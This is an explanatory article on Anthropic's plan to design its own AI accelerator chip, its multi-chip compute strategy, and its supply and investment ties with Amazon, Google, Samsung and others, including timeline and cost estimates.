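# Anthropic's in-house chip design and its Amazon Trainium and Google TPU partnerships

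## The chips that run Claude and the companies that supply them

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its developer, Anthropic, runs it in data centres on specialised chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and, more recently, AMD. In August 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it would also develop its own chip (SiliconANGLE, *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip*, 2026). The plan matters to more than Anthropic's engineers because Amazon and Google, besides supplying chips, own shares in the company, use its models and sell competing ones.

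### What the chips do

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. To produce the next token (a word or part of one), a computer converts the text so far into more lists of numbers and multiplies them by large tables of parameters, called matrices, layer after layer. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly. An accelerator is a chip built for these large matrix calculations, with thousands of small circuits that multiply and add in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) were originally designed to draw images but also suit this work. Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium were designed for AI from the start. An accelerator that a company designs for its own workloads is called a custom chip, custom silicon or an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit).

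Companies like Anthropic use accelerators for training and inference. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of text, compare the model's predictions with what actually came next, and adjust the model's parameters slightly after each batch. This continues for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also involves inference, because the model has to generate attempts at a task, called rollouts, for a scoring system to grade.

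Peter DeSantis, who heads Amazon's work on chips and AI models, expects most AI computing to go to inference, including rollouts, according to an account of a September talk that Amazon (2026) published. But Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Both can be true if much of Anthropic's research spending pays for rollouts, which are inference even though customers never see them.

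A chip's memory speed limits this work, as well as its calculation speed. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Ergo, a model Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the hardware has to read 55 gigabytes from memory for every token. A hypothetical chip that reads 5 terabytes a second would need 11 milliseconds to do this, which limits it to about 90 tokens a second for a single user. The arithmetic takes roughly two operations per parameter. If the same chip could do a quadrillion operations a second, it would finish the arithmetic in about a tenth of a millisecond, and its calculating circuits would be idle about 99 per cent of the time.

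Operators reduce the problem by handling many requests together, so that one fetch from memory serves several users. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors, still often limits the speed of a reply. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, called it the biggest bottleneck in AI in his conversation with DeSantis. But DeSantis, in Amazon's account, said that some workloads run short of power, others of bandwidth, and others of memory itself. He doubted that anyone would want a separate chip for every workload but expected more chips suited to particular ones. Amazon has already announced one, the Trainium3SR, which Xie and colleagues describe as a low-latency chip for generating text. It relies on SRAM, a fast but bulky kind of memory that sits on the processor.

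Links between chips matter because no single accelerator can hold a model of this size. Ergo's parameters would fill 1,100 gigabytes at one byte each, and an accelerator holds a few hundred at most. Engineers therefore split the model over several chips, which exchange intermediate results layer after layer. Training adds more traffic because thousands of chips process different pieces of text at the same time and must combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step can begin, so one slow link can delay all the chips.

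### From a design to rented capacity

Several kinds of company are involved in getting Claude running on an accelerator. The first is the designer, which decides how many calculating circuits the chip has, how much memory sits beside them and which instructions it can carry out. Amazon designs its chips through Annapurna Labs, an Israeli firm it bought in 2015 for a reported $350 million. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Ticker Take* (2026), Annapurna's engineers and their colleagues at other Amazon design centres have since built three families of chips: the general-purpose processor Graviton, the Nitro chip that handles the cloud's internal housekeeping, and Trainium. Google designs the TPU. Nvidia designs GPUs and sells them to cloud companies and other buyers, including SpaceX, which rents some of its GPUs to Anthropic. In co-design, chip designers and model developers work together so that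 the chip and the models that will run on it suit each other.

Many chip designers hire a design partner to turn their plans into something a factory can make. The partner contributes difficult circuits, such as the high-speed connections between chips, and may also manage manufacturing. Broadcom, an American chip company, has this role for Google and is much closer to a co-developer of the TPU than to a contractor. It develops and supplies the TPUs and has promised networking parts for Google's next AI racks until 2031, according to *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, an article by 鲍 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

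A foundry manufactures chips that others have designed. The two relevant foundries are TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. TSMC makes Trainium3, the newest Trainium generation in wide use, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, a summary of a visit by the news site TechCrunch. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, named Samsung as the reported manufacturing partner for Anthropic's own chip. Tape-out is the point at which a finished design goes to the foundry to be manufactured for the first time. A fault found later can mean revising the design and manufacturing it again, so the tape-out date is a better guide to a chip's progress than the announcement date.

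Accelerators also need stacks of very fast memory right beside the processor. SK hynix, Micron and Samsung dominate production of this memory, which gives Samsung two roles in the supply chain. All three invested in Anthropic in a 2026 funding round. In the announcement, Anthropic described them as strategic infrastructure partners whose products include memory, storage and logic chips.

A data-centre operator then houses the finished chips, powers them and keeps them cool. Electricity is often the scarcest resource on the site, so the industry measures computing capacity by the power it draws. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts for Colossus 1, a site in Memphis whose capacity Anthropic rents. That is a little under 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, and at the same rate a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would run about 730,000 of them. The number varies with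 the type of chip, and a newer chip may do far more work for the same power, so two contracts for a gigawatt can buy quite different amounts of computing.

Cloud sellers are the last step. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out computing capacity, so customers don't need to own chips or buildings. Anthropic has begun to bypass cloud sellers for part of its needs. Under a programme it calls Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the chips and facilities through these partners. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) dates the first of these agreements to around the end of September 2026.

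Amazon designs Trainium chips, operates them and sells access to them through its cloud business, AWS. For years, the only way to use a Trainium was to rent it from AWS, but Amazon will sell the chips directly to customers from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Xie and colleagues trace the decision to a reorganisation in December 2025, which moved Annapurna out of the cloud business and gave it its own accounts.

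Sellers of capacity on this scale want firm commitments before they build. A firm commitment is a minimum payment that the buyer owes once the supplier has delivered the capacity, whether or not the buyer uses it. Suppose a company commits to paying $10 million a month for a hall of chips, and the hall opens in January. If the company's sales halve in March and half the chips stand idle, it still owes $10 million for April. If the hall had opened a month late, the company would have owed nothing for January. Anthropic has this obligation to its suppliers, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Some of Anthropic's contracts are less binding. For example, SpaceX's prospectus records a cloud agreement with Anthropic that either side can cancel, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic,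 Adding It Up*.

### One model on several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, though using only one would make most of this work easier. In October 2025, it described an approach built on three platforms: Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. A year later, its prospectus, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, added AMD's GPUs.

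In an April 2026 announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that using a variety of chips let it match each workload to the chips that suit it best, and gave customers better performance and greater resilience. The claim about matching workloads is plausible given the different bottlenecks that DeSantis described, and the research firm SemiAnalysis considers Trainium especially attractive for inference and reinforcement learning. But scarcity probably matters as much as these technical reasons. In another announcement that month, Anthropic admitted that growth in demand had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours, so it had good reason to take usable capacity wherever it could find it. Using several suppliers also gives Anthropic bargaining power, because it is harder to overcharge a customer that can move its work elsewhere.

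In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the software that assigns work to its chips as a "proprietary orchestration layer". Forlini likens it to an intelligent router. It optimises which workloads run on which chips across the different cloud providers, and covers Trainium, TPUs and both makes of GPU. For example, a long training run might occupy a large Trainium cluster while customers' requests go to whichever TPUs or GPUs have room, though Anthropic keeps its actual rules for dividing the work private. Anthropic says the layer took years of significant investment, keeps costs down and reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

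A router of this kind is only useful if a working version of Claude already exists for every chip on the list, and much of the labour goes into making those versions. Developers write a model's code in a general framework, most often PyTorch. A compiler then translates it into instructions for a particular chip, and specialists write the most heavily used routines by hand to fit that chip's memory and circuits. Little of this chip-specific code carries over to another design. Schultz (2026), in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, writes that moving to new chips has meant rewriting and revalidating code that developers had spent months perfecting, and that engineering time is the biggest expense for many companies.

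Schultz writes for Amazon, and the article promotes TorchNeuron as a remedy that lets existing PyTorch code run on Trainium after changing one setting. In Amazon's demonstration, the same training script ran on a conventional chip and on Trainium, and the model learned at the same rate on both. That is progress for a small firm that wants to try the hardware, but it helps Anthropic less, because code that runs on a chip may still use only part of its speed. Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips in April 2026, so a one per cent efficiency gain across them would add as much computing capacity as about 10,000 more chips. At that scale hand-tuning is worth the effort, though Anthropic has to repeat it for each chip design.

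Anthropic also has to check that users get the same quality of answer whichever chip serves them. In the late summer of 2025 some did not, because of three overlapping faults that InfoQ (2025) summarised from Anthropic's report. One sent requests to the wrong servers and at its worst hour affected 16 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another was a faulty setting on TPU servers, which corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days. The third was a latent bug in the TPU compiler. It affected a step that picks out the most likely next tokens, and it disturbed answers from the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. The first two kinds of fault can also occur at a company with a single type of chip, while the compiler fault was specific to one platform. Using several platforms made all three harder to find, because the symptoms differed between platforms and suggested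 no common cause. Anthropic says that each platform needs its own optimisations and that it holds them all to strict standards of equivalence. If it built its own chip, it would have another platform to optimise and check.

### The four roles of Amazon and Google

Amazon and Google are primarily suppliers to Anthropic, providing chips of their own design and the data centres that house them. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, a title it has not given to Google.

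Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic. Forlini reported that the prospectus calls their investments "significant" and leaves open the possibility that they will invest more. Since Anthropic buys computing from both companies, they can get part of that money back as payment. Their investments need not give them control of Anthropic. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". It doesn't name the holders, but the description fits both companies.

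Amazon and Google use Claude themselves, according to Forlini, and they also bring in other customers. Through Amazon's Bedrock service, businesses can choose among many companies' models and pay for them on their ordinary AWS bill. Google's equivalent, long known as Vertex AI, is now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. By Anthropic's count, more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock in April 2026. Amazon therefore has a reason to want Claude to do well apart from its shares in Anthropic and its chips.

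The last role is competitor. Google's Gemini models compete directly with Claude, and Google needs TPUs to train and run them. Amazon was long the milder rival, but it now offers Ergo, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. Each company must divide its chips between its own models and Anthropic's, and Anthropic lists this conflict among the risks in its prospectus. Microsoft, which sells Claude through Azure, has the same four roles, but Anthropic has named accelerators from Amazon, Google and Nvidia as Claude's main platforms.

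## Anthropic's own chip project

In April 2026, Reuters reported in a story that NDTV (2026) republished that Anthropic was considering designing its own accelerators because AI companies could not buy enough of them. One of Reuters's three sources said Anthropic had not settled on a design or put together a team, and all three thought it might still decide only to buy chips. Anthropic declined to comment. Earlier that week, it had announced that its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

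A new chip needs space at a foundry and memory from the same few manufacturers that supply everyone else. Designing one therefore helps relieve a shortage only if Anthropic finds manufacturing capacity that its present suppliers are not already using. This makes the choice of foundry important, and the next reports were about that choice.

### The talks with Samsung

By the start of July, Anthropic had begun early work on a chip and had talked to Samsung about manufacturing it, according to three people cited in The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. It was still uncertain whether Anthropic would go ahead. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, wrote that the company had not committed to a design. 박 (2026), in *앤스로픽, 삼성전자 2나노 검토…AI 칩 생산 논의*, reported from South Korea that Anthropic was looking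 at Samsung's 2-nanometre process. "2-nanometre" is a trade name for a generation of manufacturing technology, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area.

Within two weeks, the press was reporting an order rather than talks. On 14 July, Zafar (2026) wrote in *Samsung Reportedly Lands Anthropic as Foundry Customer* that Samsung had reportedly secured the manufacturing contract. 钟 (2026), in *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺*, attributed the claim to NewsWorks, a Korean outlet that cited unnamed people in the industry. Some headlines omitted "reportedly", including Design & Reuse's *Samsung Foundry to Manufacture Anthropic AI ASIC on 2 nm Node*. But 钟 also repeated The Information's account that the chip's function and specification were still undecided and detailed design had not begun. Both accounts could be true, because a foundry can reserve capacity for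 a chip before it is designed, though an order at that stage could hardly be more than a reservation.

Anthropic had a good commercial reason to choose Samsung. TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity is full until 2028 or 2029, according to the industry analysis that 钟 relays, while Samsung expects to begin mass production at its new plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2027. Samsung could also supply the memory and the packaging. But it may offer less relief from the shortage than this suggests. 钟 puts Samsung's backlog of 2-nanometre orders at close to 50 trillion won, including orders for Google's TPU, so Anthropic could be competing for factory space with Google, one of its own suppliers.

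### The August statement and the first hires

On 5 August an Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was building an in-house team to design custom chips for Claude. It was the first time Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the project, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. Anthropic intends to co-design the chips and its models so that Claude runs faster and more efficiently "at the scale our customers need".

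The spokesperson called the project "the latest step in our multi-chip approach", a phrase that Fstoppers' *Anthropic Builds a Chip Team as AI Demand Surges* takes from Ars Technica's coverage. Anthropic told reporters that it would keep using hardware from AWS, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Is Hiring Engineers to Build Its Own AI Chips* (2026) took this to mean that the new chip would complement that hardware, not replace it. That is a fair reading for the next few years, when Anthropic will have no chip of its own to switch to and will still owe large sums under its existing contracts. But Anthropic did not commit to any quantities, so it could keep all four suppliers and still use its own chip for most of its later growth.

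The statement offers Nvidia and AMD some reassurance about the near future but little about the longer term. The August reports by Reuters, The Next Web and TechRepublic include no comment from either company on the project. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026) argued in November that companies selling accelerators face a shrinking market as AI developers take chip design in-house. This may eventually prove right, but Anthropic's chip cannot take sales from anyone until a foundry is producing it in volume, and buyers currently want more accelerators than the industry can make.

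Anthropic had already begun to recruit people who had worked on such projects. The Next Web took the hiring of Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme, as a sign that Anthropic was moving from exploration to development. On 21 August Anthropic announced the more senior appointment of Amir Salek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026) describes him as a founder of Google's custom chip programme who ran its TPU business until 2022, and credits him with delivering the first seven generations of the TPU. He joined Anthropic's compute team and reports to James Bradbury.

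According to 鲍, Salek spent eight years at Nvidia, where he founded and led a team designing systems-on-chip, before Google recruited him in 2013 to start a chip business from scratch. After leaving Google, he worked on semiconductor and AI investments at Cerberus Capital Management. His job at Anthropic is to build and lead the design team. His appointment is better evidence that Anthropic is serious than the statement was, because he has already led Google from having no accelerator of its own through several generations of them. He did that with a strong outside partner, Broadcom, and Anthropic's job listings describe a similar arrangement.

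鲍 also reports a first order by Anthropic, worth about $250 million, for chips from Fractile, a British start-up. This is separate from the in-house project, since Anthropic would be buying another company's design. The order suggests that Anthropic is willing to try a young supplier while its own chip is years away. It is small beside Anthropic's data-centre contracts, which 鲍 puts at tens of billions of dollars. It would also give Anthropic's engineers one more kind of chip to write code for.

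In early November several outlets reported that Anthropic had a chip team of 15 people and that Claude was speeding up their work. The story originated in The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. 24/7 Wall St. took it from an X post that credited The Information, and 钛媒体's *Anthropic据报利用Claude模型辅助自研芯片设计* attributed it to unspecified reports, adding that Anthropic had disclosed the details at recent meetings with investors. The number of articles adds little to the evidence, because the claims all come from Anthropic describing its own product to prospective investors. The team's size is a simple fact that Anthropic had little reason to get wrong, but how much time Claude saves is much more a matter of judgement.

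### How much of the chip Anthropic means to design

The job listings show more about what Anthropic will do itself than the statement does. Anthropic (2026) advertised for silicon engineers at salaries of $320,000 to $485,000 and wanted people who had personally contributed to a chip that "taped out and shipped". Candidates could come from any of eight specialisms.

Front-end designers write a description of the chip's logic, known as RTL (register-transfer level), in a specialised language. Before the chip is manufactured, verification engineers check that this logic meets the specification. Physical designers turn the logic into a layout that places every transistor and routes every wire. Design-for-test specialists add circuits that help the factory find defective chips. Analog and mixed-signal engineers work on parts that handle continuously varying voltages, such as high-speed links.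 The technology and foundry specialists choose a manufacturing process and deal with the company that runs it. Others maintain the design software. The last group works on the package, which joins the processor to its memory, and makes sure that signals and power reach both cleanly.

These fields cover nearly the whole path from a specification to a packaged chip, but the listing's sample projects suggest that Anthropic plans to do only part of that work itself. Even a company that contracts out its layout needs a physical designer to judge the result. One sample project is to specify a compute datapath, the circuits that do the multiplying, and to defend the choice of number format. That choice is central to co-design. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight would halve the data the chip has to fetch for every token, from 55 gigabytes to 27.5 for Amazon's Ergo, but only a developer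 that knows its models well can judge how much precision they can lose.

In another sample project, engineers set up the front-end work from scratch and then hand regular releases of the design to an "ASIC partner". They also make quick trial layouts of a critical block to learn early whether an architectural idea needs too much power or space. The partner probably does the final layout of the whole chip. Anthropic expects its engineers to select and qualify existing designs for the circuits that drive signals on and off the chip, and it plans to agree on a factory testing procedure with its partner.

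In a second advertisement, *Technical Program Manager, Silicon*, Anthropic writes that it has "decided to take design authority" over the hardware and that the project is "a partner-heavy program by design". The manager would supervise design-service firms, licensors of ready-made circuits, the foundry, and the companies that package and test the chips. Anthropic thus appears to want to control the architecture, the specification and much of the logic, and to buy most of the rest. This resembles the division of labour between Google and Broadcom.

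Anthropic would decide what its future chip does, but it would still depend on a foundry, memory makers and probably a design partner. The Next Web therefore went too far in describing the chip as an option that Anthropic "controls entirely". Anthropic could take over more of the work in a second or third generation, since its silicon engineers' duties include deciding what to build, buy or license, and it prefers candidates who have worked on both partner-executed and fully in-house projects.

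### From architecture to volume production

Engineers begin a chip project by choosing its architecture. They compare different balances of calculating circuits, memory and links by simulating the models they expect the chip to run. They have to plan years ahead, because a chip whose architecture they settle in early 2027 may still be running models in 2031. Anthropic's chip designers can at least ask its researchers what models they plan to build, while an outside supplier can learn this only as far as Anthropic allows.

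Detailed design and verification follow, largely in parallel. SiliconANGLE explains that engineers first run a virtual version of the chip in a simulator and later load the design onto an FPGA, a chip that can imitate other chips in hardware. Neither method can test every possible input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Engineers also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a circuit obeys a given rule for every possible input. It works best on small blocks, and engineers still have to come up with the right rules.

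After tape-out, the foundry makes masks, the stencils it uses to print the circuits, and puts silicon wafers through a series of steps that takes months on an advanced process. When the first samples arrive, engineers power them up, run software on them and look for faults, a stage called bring-up. They can work around some faults in software, but others require correcting the design, making new masks and waiting for more wafers. Volume production starts once the design is sound, and the finished chips need packaging, testing and installation in data centres.

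The durations in the table are round planning assumptions for a large accelerator on an advanced process, since Anthropic has published no schedule. Both columns start in September 2026, just after Salek's appointment.

| Stage | Fast case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and specification | 3 months | 6 months |
| Detailed design, verification and layout | 6 months | 15 months |
| Tape-out to first samples | 4 months | 5 months |
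| Bring-up and testing | 4 months | 6 months |
| Correction and second manufacture | none | 6 months |
| Volume manufacture and installation | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total | 23 months | 44 months |
| Start of volume use | August 2028 | May 2030 |

The fast case allows nine months from the first architectural decisions to tape-out. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to design OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, according to SiliconANGLE. That figure is optimistic for Anthropic, because OpenAI had engaged Broadcom in 2024 and may have done much of its architectural work before the nine months began. The fast case also assumes that a design partner starts work at once, that the first samples need no correction, and that Anthropic has already secured foundry space and memory. Tape-out would come around June 2027, and volume production would begin around February 2028. Samsung's Taylor plant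 could be ready by then if it opens on time.

August 2028 is therefore about the earliest plausible date for using the chip in volume, and some time in 2029 seems more likely. Anthropic could save three months if it had already finished the architecture by September 2026, and a little more if it ordered production wafers before testing was complete, at the risk of having to scrap them. OpenAI's project offers a rough check. OpenAI began working with Broadcom in 2024, according to The Information, and its target for deployment is late 2026, according to The Next Web. The same two to three years, counted from September 2026, would end between September 2028 and September 2029.

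Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources cited by Reuters. The money pays for skilled engineers and for making sure that manufacturing produces no defects. Fifteen engineers at the top of Anthropic's advertised salary range would cost about $7 million a year, excluding shares and benefits, so most of a budget that size would have to go to partners, licences, software, masks and test manufacturing, or to a much larger team later.

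The half-billion dollars also covers only the design, and each chip costs extra to make. The design adds $2,500 to the cost of each chip if Anthropic makes 200,000 of them, and $500 if it makes a million. If each in-house chip saved Anthropic a hypothetical $5,000 over buying a similar one, the company would recover the design cost after 100,000 chips. It could plausibly reach that number, since it was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips in April 2026. The greater financial risk is that the chip arrives late or performs poorly, and Anthropic has to pay for the design and still buy accelerators elsewhere.

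### Whether Claude can shorten the schedule

According to 钛媒体's account of the November story, Anthropic's engineers have found that Claude reduces design time compared with conventional methods at large chip companies such as Nvidia and AMD. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude’s Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) points out that this comparison relies on estimates of how Nvidia and AMD work, not measured times from equivalent projects. Anthropic's team was still hiring in August, so it could hardly have finished a chip of its own to measure by November.

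The comparison is also hard to make fairly because Nvidia's GPUs have to run a huge range of software for thousands of customers, whereas Anthropic needs a chip that runs Claude. A simpler product would take less time to specify and verify even if the engineers used no AI. Jalapeño's nine months are better evidence because they are for an actual chip, and SiliconANGLE credits the speed to OpenAI and Broadcom automating manual tasks with AI. But Broadcom also had long experience designing accelerators, and nobody has built the same chip without AI to measure how much each contributed.

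Still, much of the work before tape-out is the kind Claude does well, because RTL is code and so are the tests engineers write for it. One sample project Anthropic gives is a Claude-assisted method for reviewing RTL, sorting out gaps in test coverage or checking specifications for contradictions. Anthropic wants the engineer to report "honestly on what it did and did not do". As of August, Anthropic was still finding out where Claude helped.

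Anthropic is also training Claude to do this work better. In another listing, it sought a research engineer to create reinforcement-learning tasks in writing RTL, verifying designs and improving layouts. The job is in the group that trains Claude to write code, and its purpose is to improve the model's ability to design chips in general, although SiliconANGLE took the listing as a sign that Anthropic would automate part of its own chip's verification. Anthropic's chip team could benefit, as could other chip designers if Anthropic released the improved models.

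The time this could save depends on the stage. In the fast case, 14 of the 23 months come after tape-out and are spent waiting for wafers, testing samples or installing hardware. Claude can help engineers diagnose a faulty sample, but it cannot shorten a wafer's time in the factory. Even if design had taken no time and tape-out had happened in September 2026, volume use would not have begun until November 2027. The estimate of nine months before tape-out is already based on the pace of an AI-assisted project, so subtracting more time for Claude's help would partly count the same benefit twice.

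AI assistance could save more time in the slower case. Halving the 21 months before tape-out would bring volume use forward from May 2030 to about June 2029. If better verification also caught the fault that would have forced a second manufacturing run, the date would move to around December 2028. Claude might therefore help most by finding a serious bug that everyone else had missed, which could save six months. By these estimates, AI assistance makes volume use in late 2028 or 2029 considerably more likely, but gives little reason to expect it before 2028.

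### What Anthropic has left unannounced

Anthropic has confirmed that the project exists, that it will co-design the chip with its models, and that Salek has joined. Its listings also show that it will rely on outside partners for much of the work. It gave Reuters no timeline and did not say whether it would manufacture the chips itself. The listings imply that an outside foundry will make them, and building a factory for advanced chips would be a far larger undertaking than anything the listings describe. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its software assigning work to chips that were all designed by other companies.

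Reports of Samsung's role still rely on unnamed sources. 鲍 wrote in August that Anthropic planned to design hardware and models together with Samsung, but the co-design plan Anthropic has described publicly involves its own chip team and its own models. Samsung's investment in Anthropic makes a manufacturing deal more plausible but doesn't confirm one.

The most detailed specification in circulation, and the least reliable, comes from the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, which names no source. Its October article *Samsung 2nm-es chippel erősít az Anthropic* (2026) described a chip that Broadcom would design and Samsung would make in South Korea on its 2-nanometre process, with a first run of about 200,000. Each chip would perform 4,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, draw 1,300 watts and carry 192 or 288 gigabytes of memory. The figures are at least physically reasonable,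 since 200,000 such chips would draw 260 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, somewhat less than the 300 megawatts of the Colossus 1 site in Memphis.

Some of these details fit poorly with the July reports. The analysts cited by 钟 thought Samsung's advantages were its Texas plant and HBM4, a newer type of memory, but HardverFokusz.hu reports that Samsung will make the chip in South Korea with the older HBM3E. The plan may have changed, Samsung may intend to make the first batch in South Korea and later ones in Texas, or one or both accounts may be wrong. Broadcom is a plausible design partner because it already supplies Anthropic's TPUs, but someone could also have guessed its involvement for the same reason.

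Anthropic also has not announced whether the chip is for inference only. Martindale called it an inference chip in August, and SiliconANGLE thought this likely because serving a model is often an AI company's largest infrastructure expense. 24/7 Wall St., relaying the November report, wrote that the chips would both train and run Claude. Anthropic's wording about making Claude run faster suggests inference but does not rule out training. The listings also suggest inference, since they describe co-design work with Anthropic's inference, kernel, compiler and infrastructure groups but do not mention a training group. A first chip for inference would also be easier to introduce, because Anthropic could give it a small share of customers' requests and send them elsewhere if something went wrong, while a fault in a large training run can hold up thousands of chips at once. An inference chip could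 still help with training by generating rollouts for reinforcement learning.

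## Amazon's Trainium: the ten-year agreement and the shared design work

Anthropic is unlikely to have its own chip in volume before late 2028, and it has already committed to using Amazon's chips well beyond then. In April 2026, the two companies announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years. According to Amazon, the agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option on later generations. It also includes tens of millions of Graviton processor cores and more capacity for running Claude in Asia and Europe.

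The agreement gives Anthropic up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic's announcement called this "new capacity", which suggests that it comes on top of the million or more Trainium2 chips the company was already using. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, Amazon links tighten* reported that the first part, nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3, was due by the end of 2026.

### A minimum in dollars and a maximum in gigawatts

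The 2 November version of Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to a minimum of $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, as Sean reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). This is consistent with the commitment announced in April of "more than" $100 billion over ten years.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay Amazon the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. If Anthropic had spent $90 billion by April 2036, for example, it would owe about $20 billion more for computing it had never used.

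Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described the April deal as a commitment by Anthropic to run its models on Trainium "for the next decade". The disclosed minimum is looser, because it covers spending with AWS, including on Graviton, and does not specify how many Trainium chips Anthropic must use or for how long.

The $110 billion is a minimum and the five gigawatts is a maximum, and the minimum probably would not pay for all five gigawatts. Over ten years, it averages $11 billion a year, or $2.2 billion for each of the five gigawatts. If a gigawatt of chips and buildings cost a hypothetical $30 billion and lasted six years, it would cost $5 billion a year before electricity. At that price, all five gigawatts would cost at least $25 billion a year, and Anthropic could meet its minimum by taking only about two.

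### What Amazon has invested, and on what conditions

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026. It invested another $5 billion when it announced the agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, tied to "certain commercial milestones". Its total investment could reach $33 billion.

Amazon's April announcement mentions $20 billion of further financing, while accounts of Anthropic's prospectus mention $15 billion, because $5 billion of the promised money had arrived by then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) lists Amazon's investments as $8 billion in convertible notes and two $5 billion purchases of non-voting preferred shares, a total of $18 billion by 30 June. The second purchase came out of the $20 billion.

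The remaining money comes in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its contracts with Amazon, according to Zinner. Rijo noted in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) that Anthropic blacked out the amounts of capacity that unlock each step in the published contracts. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much Amazon capacity Anthropic must take to receive the full sum. If Anthropic moved much of its later growth to its own chip, it might reach the last milestones late or not at all. It could absorb the delay or loss of that money, since it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

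Published values for Amazon's stake vary far more than the sums it paid in, partly because Anthropic's valuation rose so fast during 2026.

| Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 filing | $74.2 billion | Paper value of Amazon's notes and shares, at Anthropic's February valuation |
| 30 June 2026 | $18 billion | Cash Amazon had invested |
| 30 September 2026 | $238.7 billion | Value of the notes and shares in Amazon's accounts |
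| 19 November 2026 | $160.7 billion | Shares Amazon held after Anthropic's stock-market listing, at $83 each |
| 19 November 2026 | $289.2 billion | Those shares plus the ones Amazon can still claim through its notes |

The first value, which Fortune (2026) took from a company filing, assumed that Anthropic was worth $380 billion. At the listing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. The value also depends on accounting methods. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that on 30 September Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion.

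The gap between the last two rows comes from the notes, which are interest-free loans that turn into shares. Amazon made them when Anthropic was worth far less. The $6.2 billion still outstanding at the listing can convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each, according to capefearadvisors. Amazon received only 293 million of those shares at the listing, because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12 per cent. Amazon can waive the cap but has chosen not to. The remaining notes will convert as room opens up under the cap, or Anthropic will repay them when they fall due.

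After the listing Amazon held 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, despite a 12 per cent cap. The contract most likely measures the cap against a larger number of shares. Amazon holds 10.7 per cent of the total of about 18.1 billion shares that includes those Anthropic may yet issue to employees, noteholders and others. Without the cap, Amazon would hold 23.6 per cent of the shares outstanding. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a combined figure of 28 per cent for the two companies, which counts only shares they already hold.

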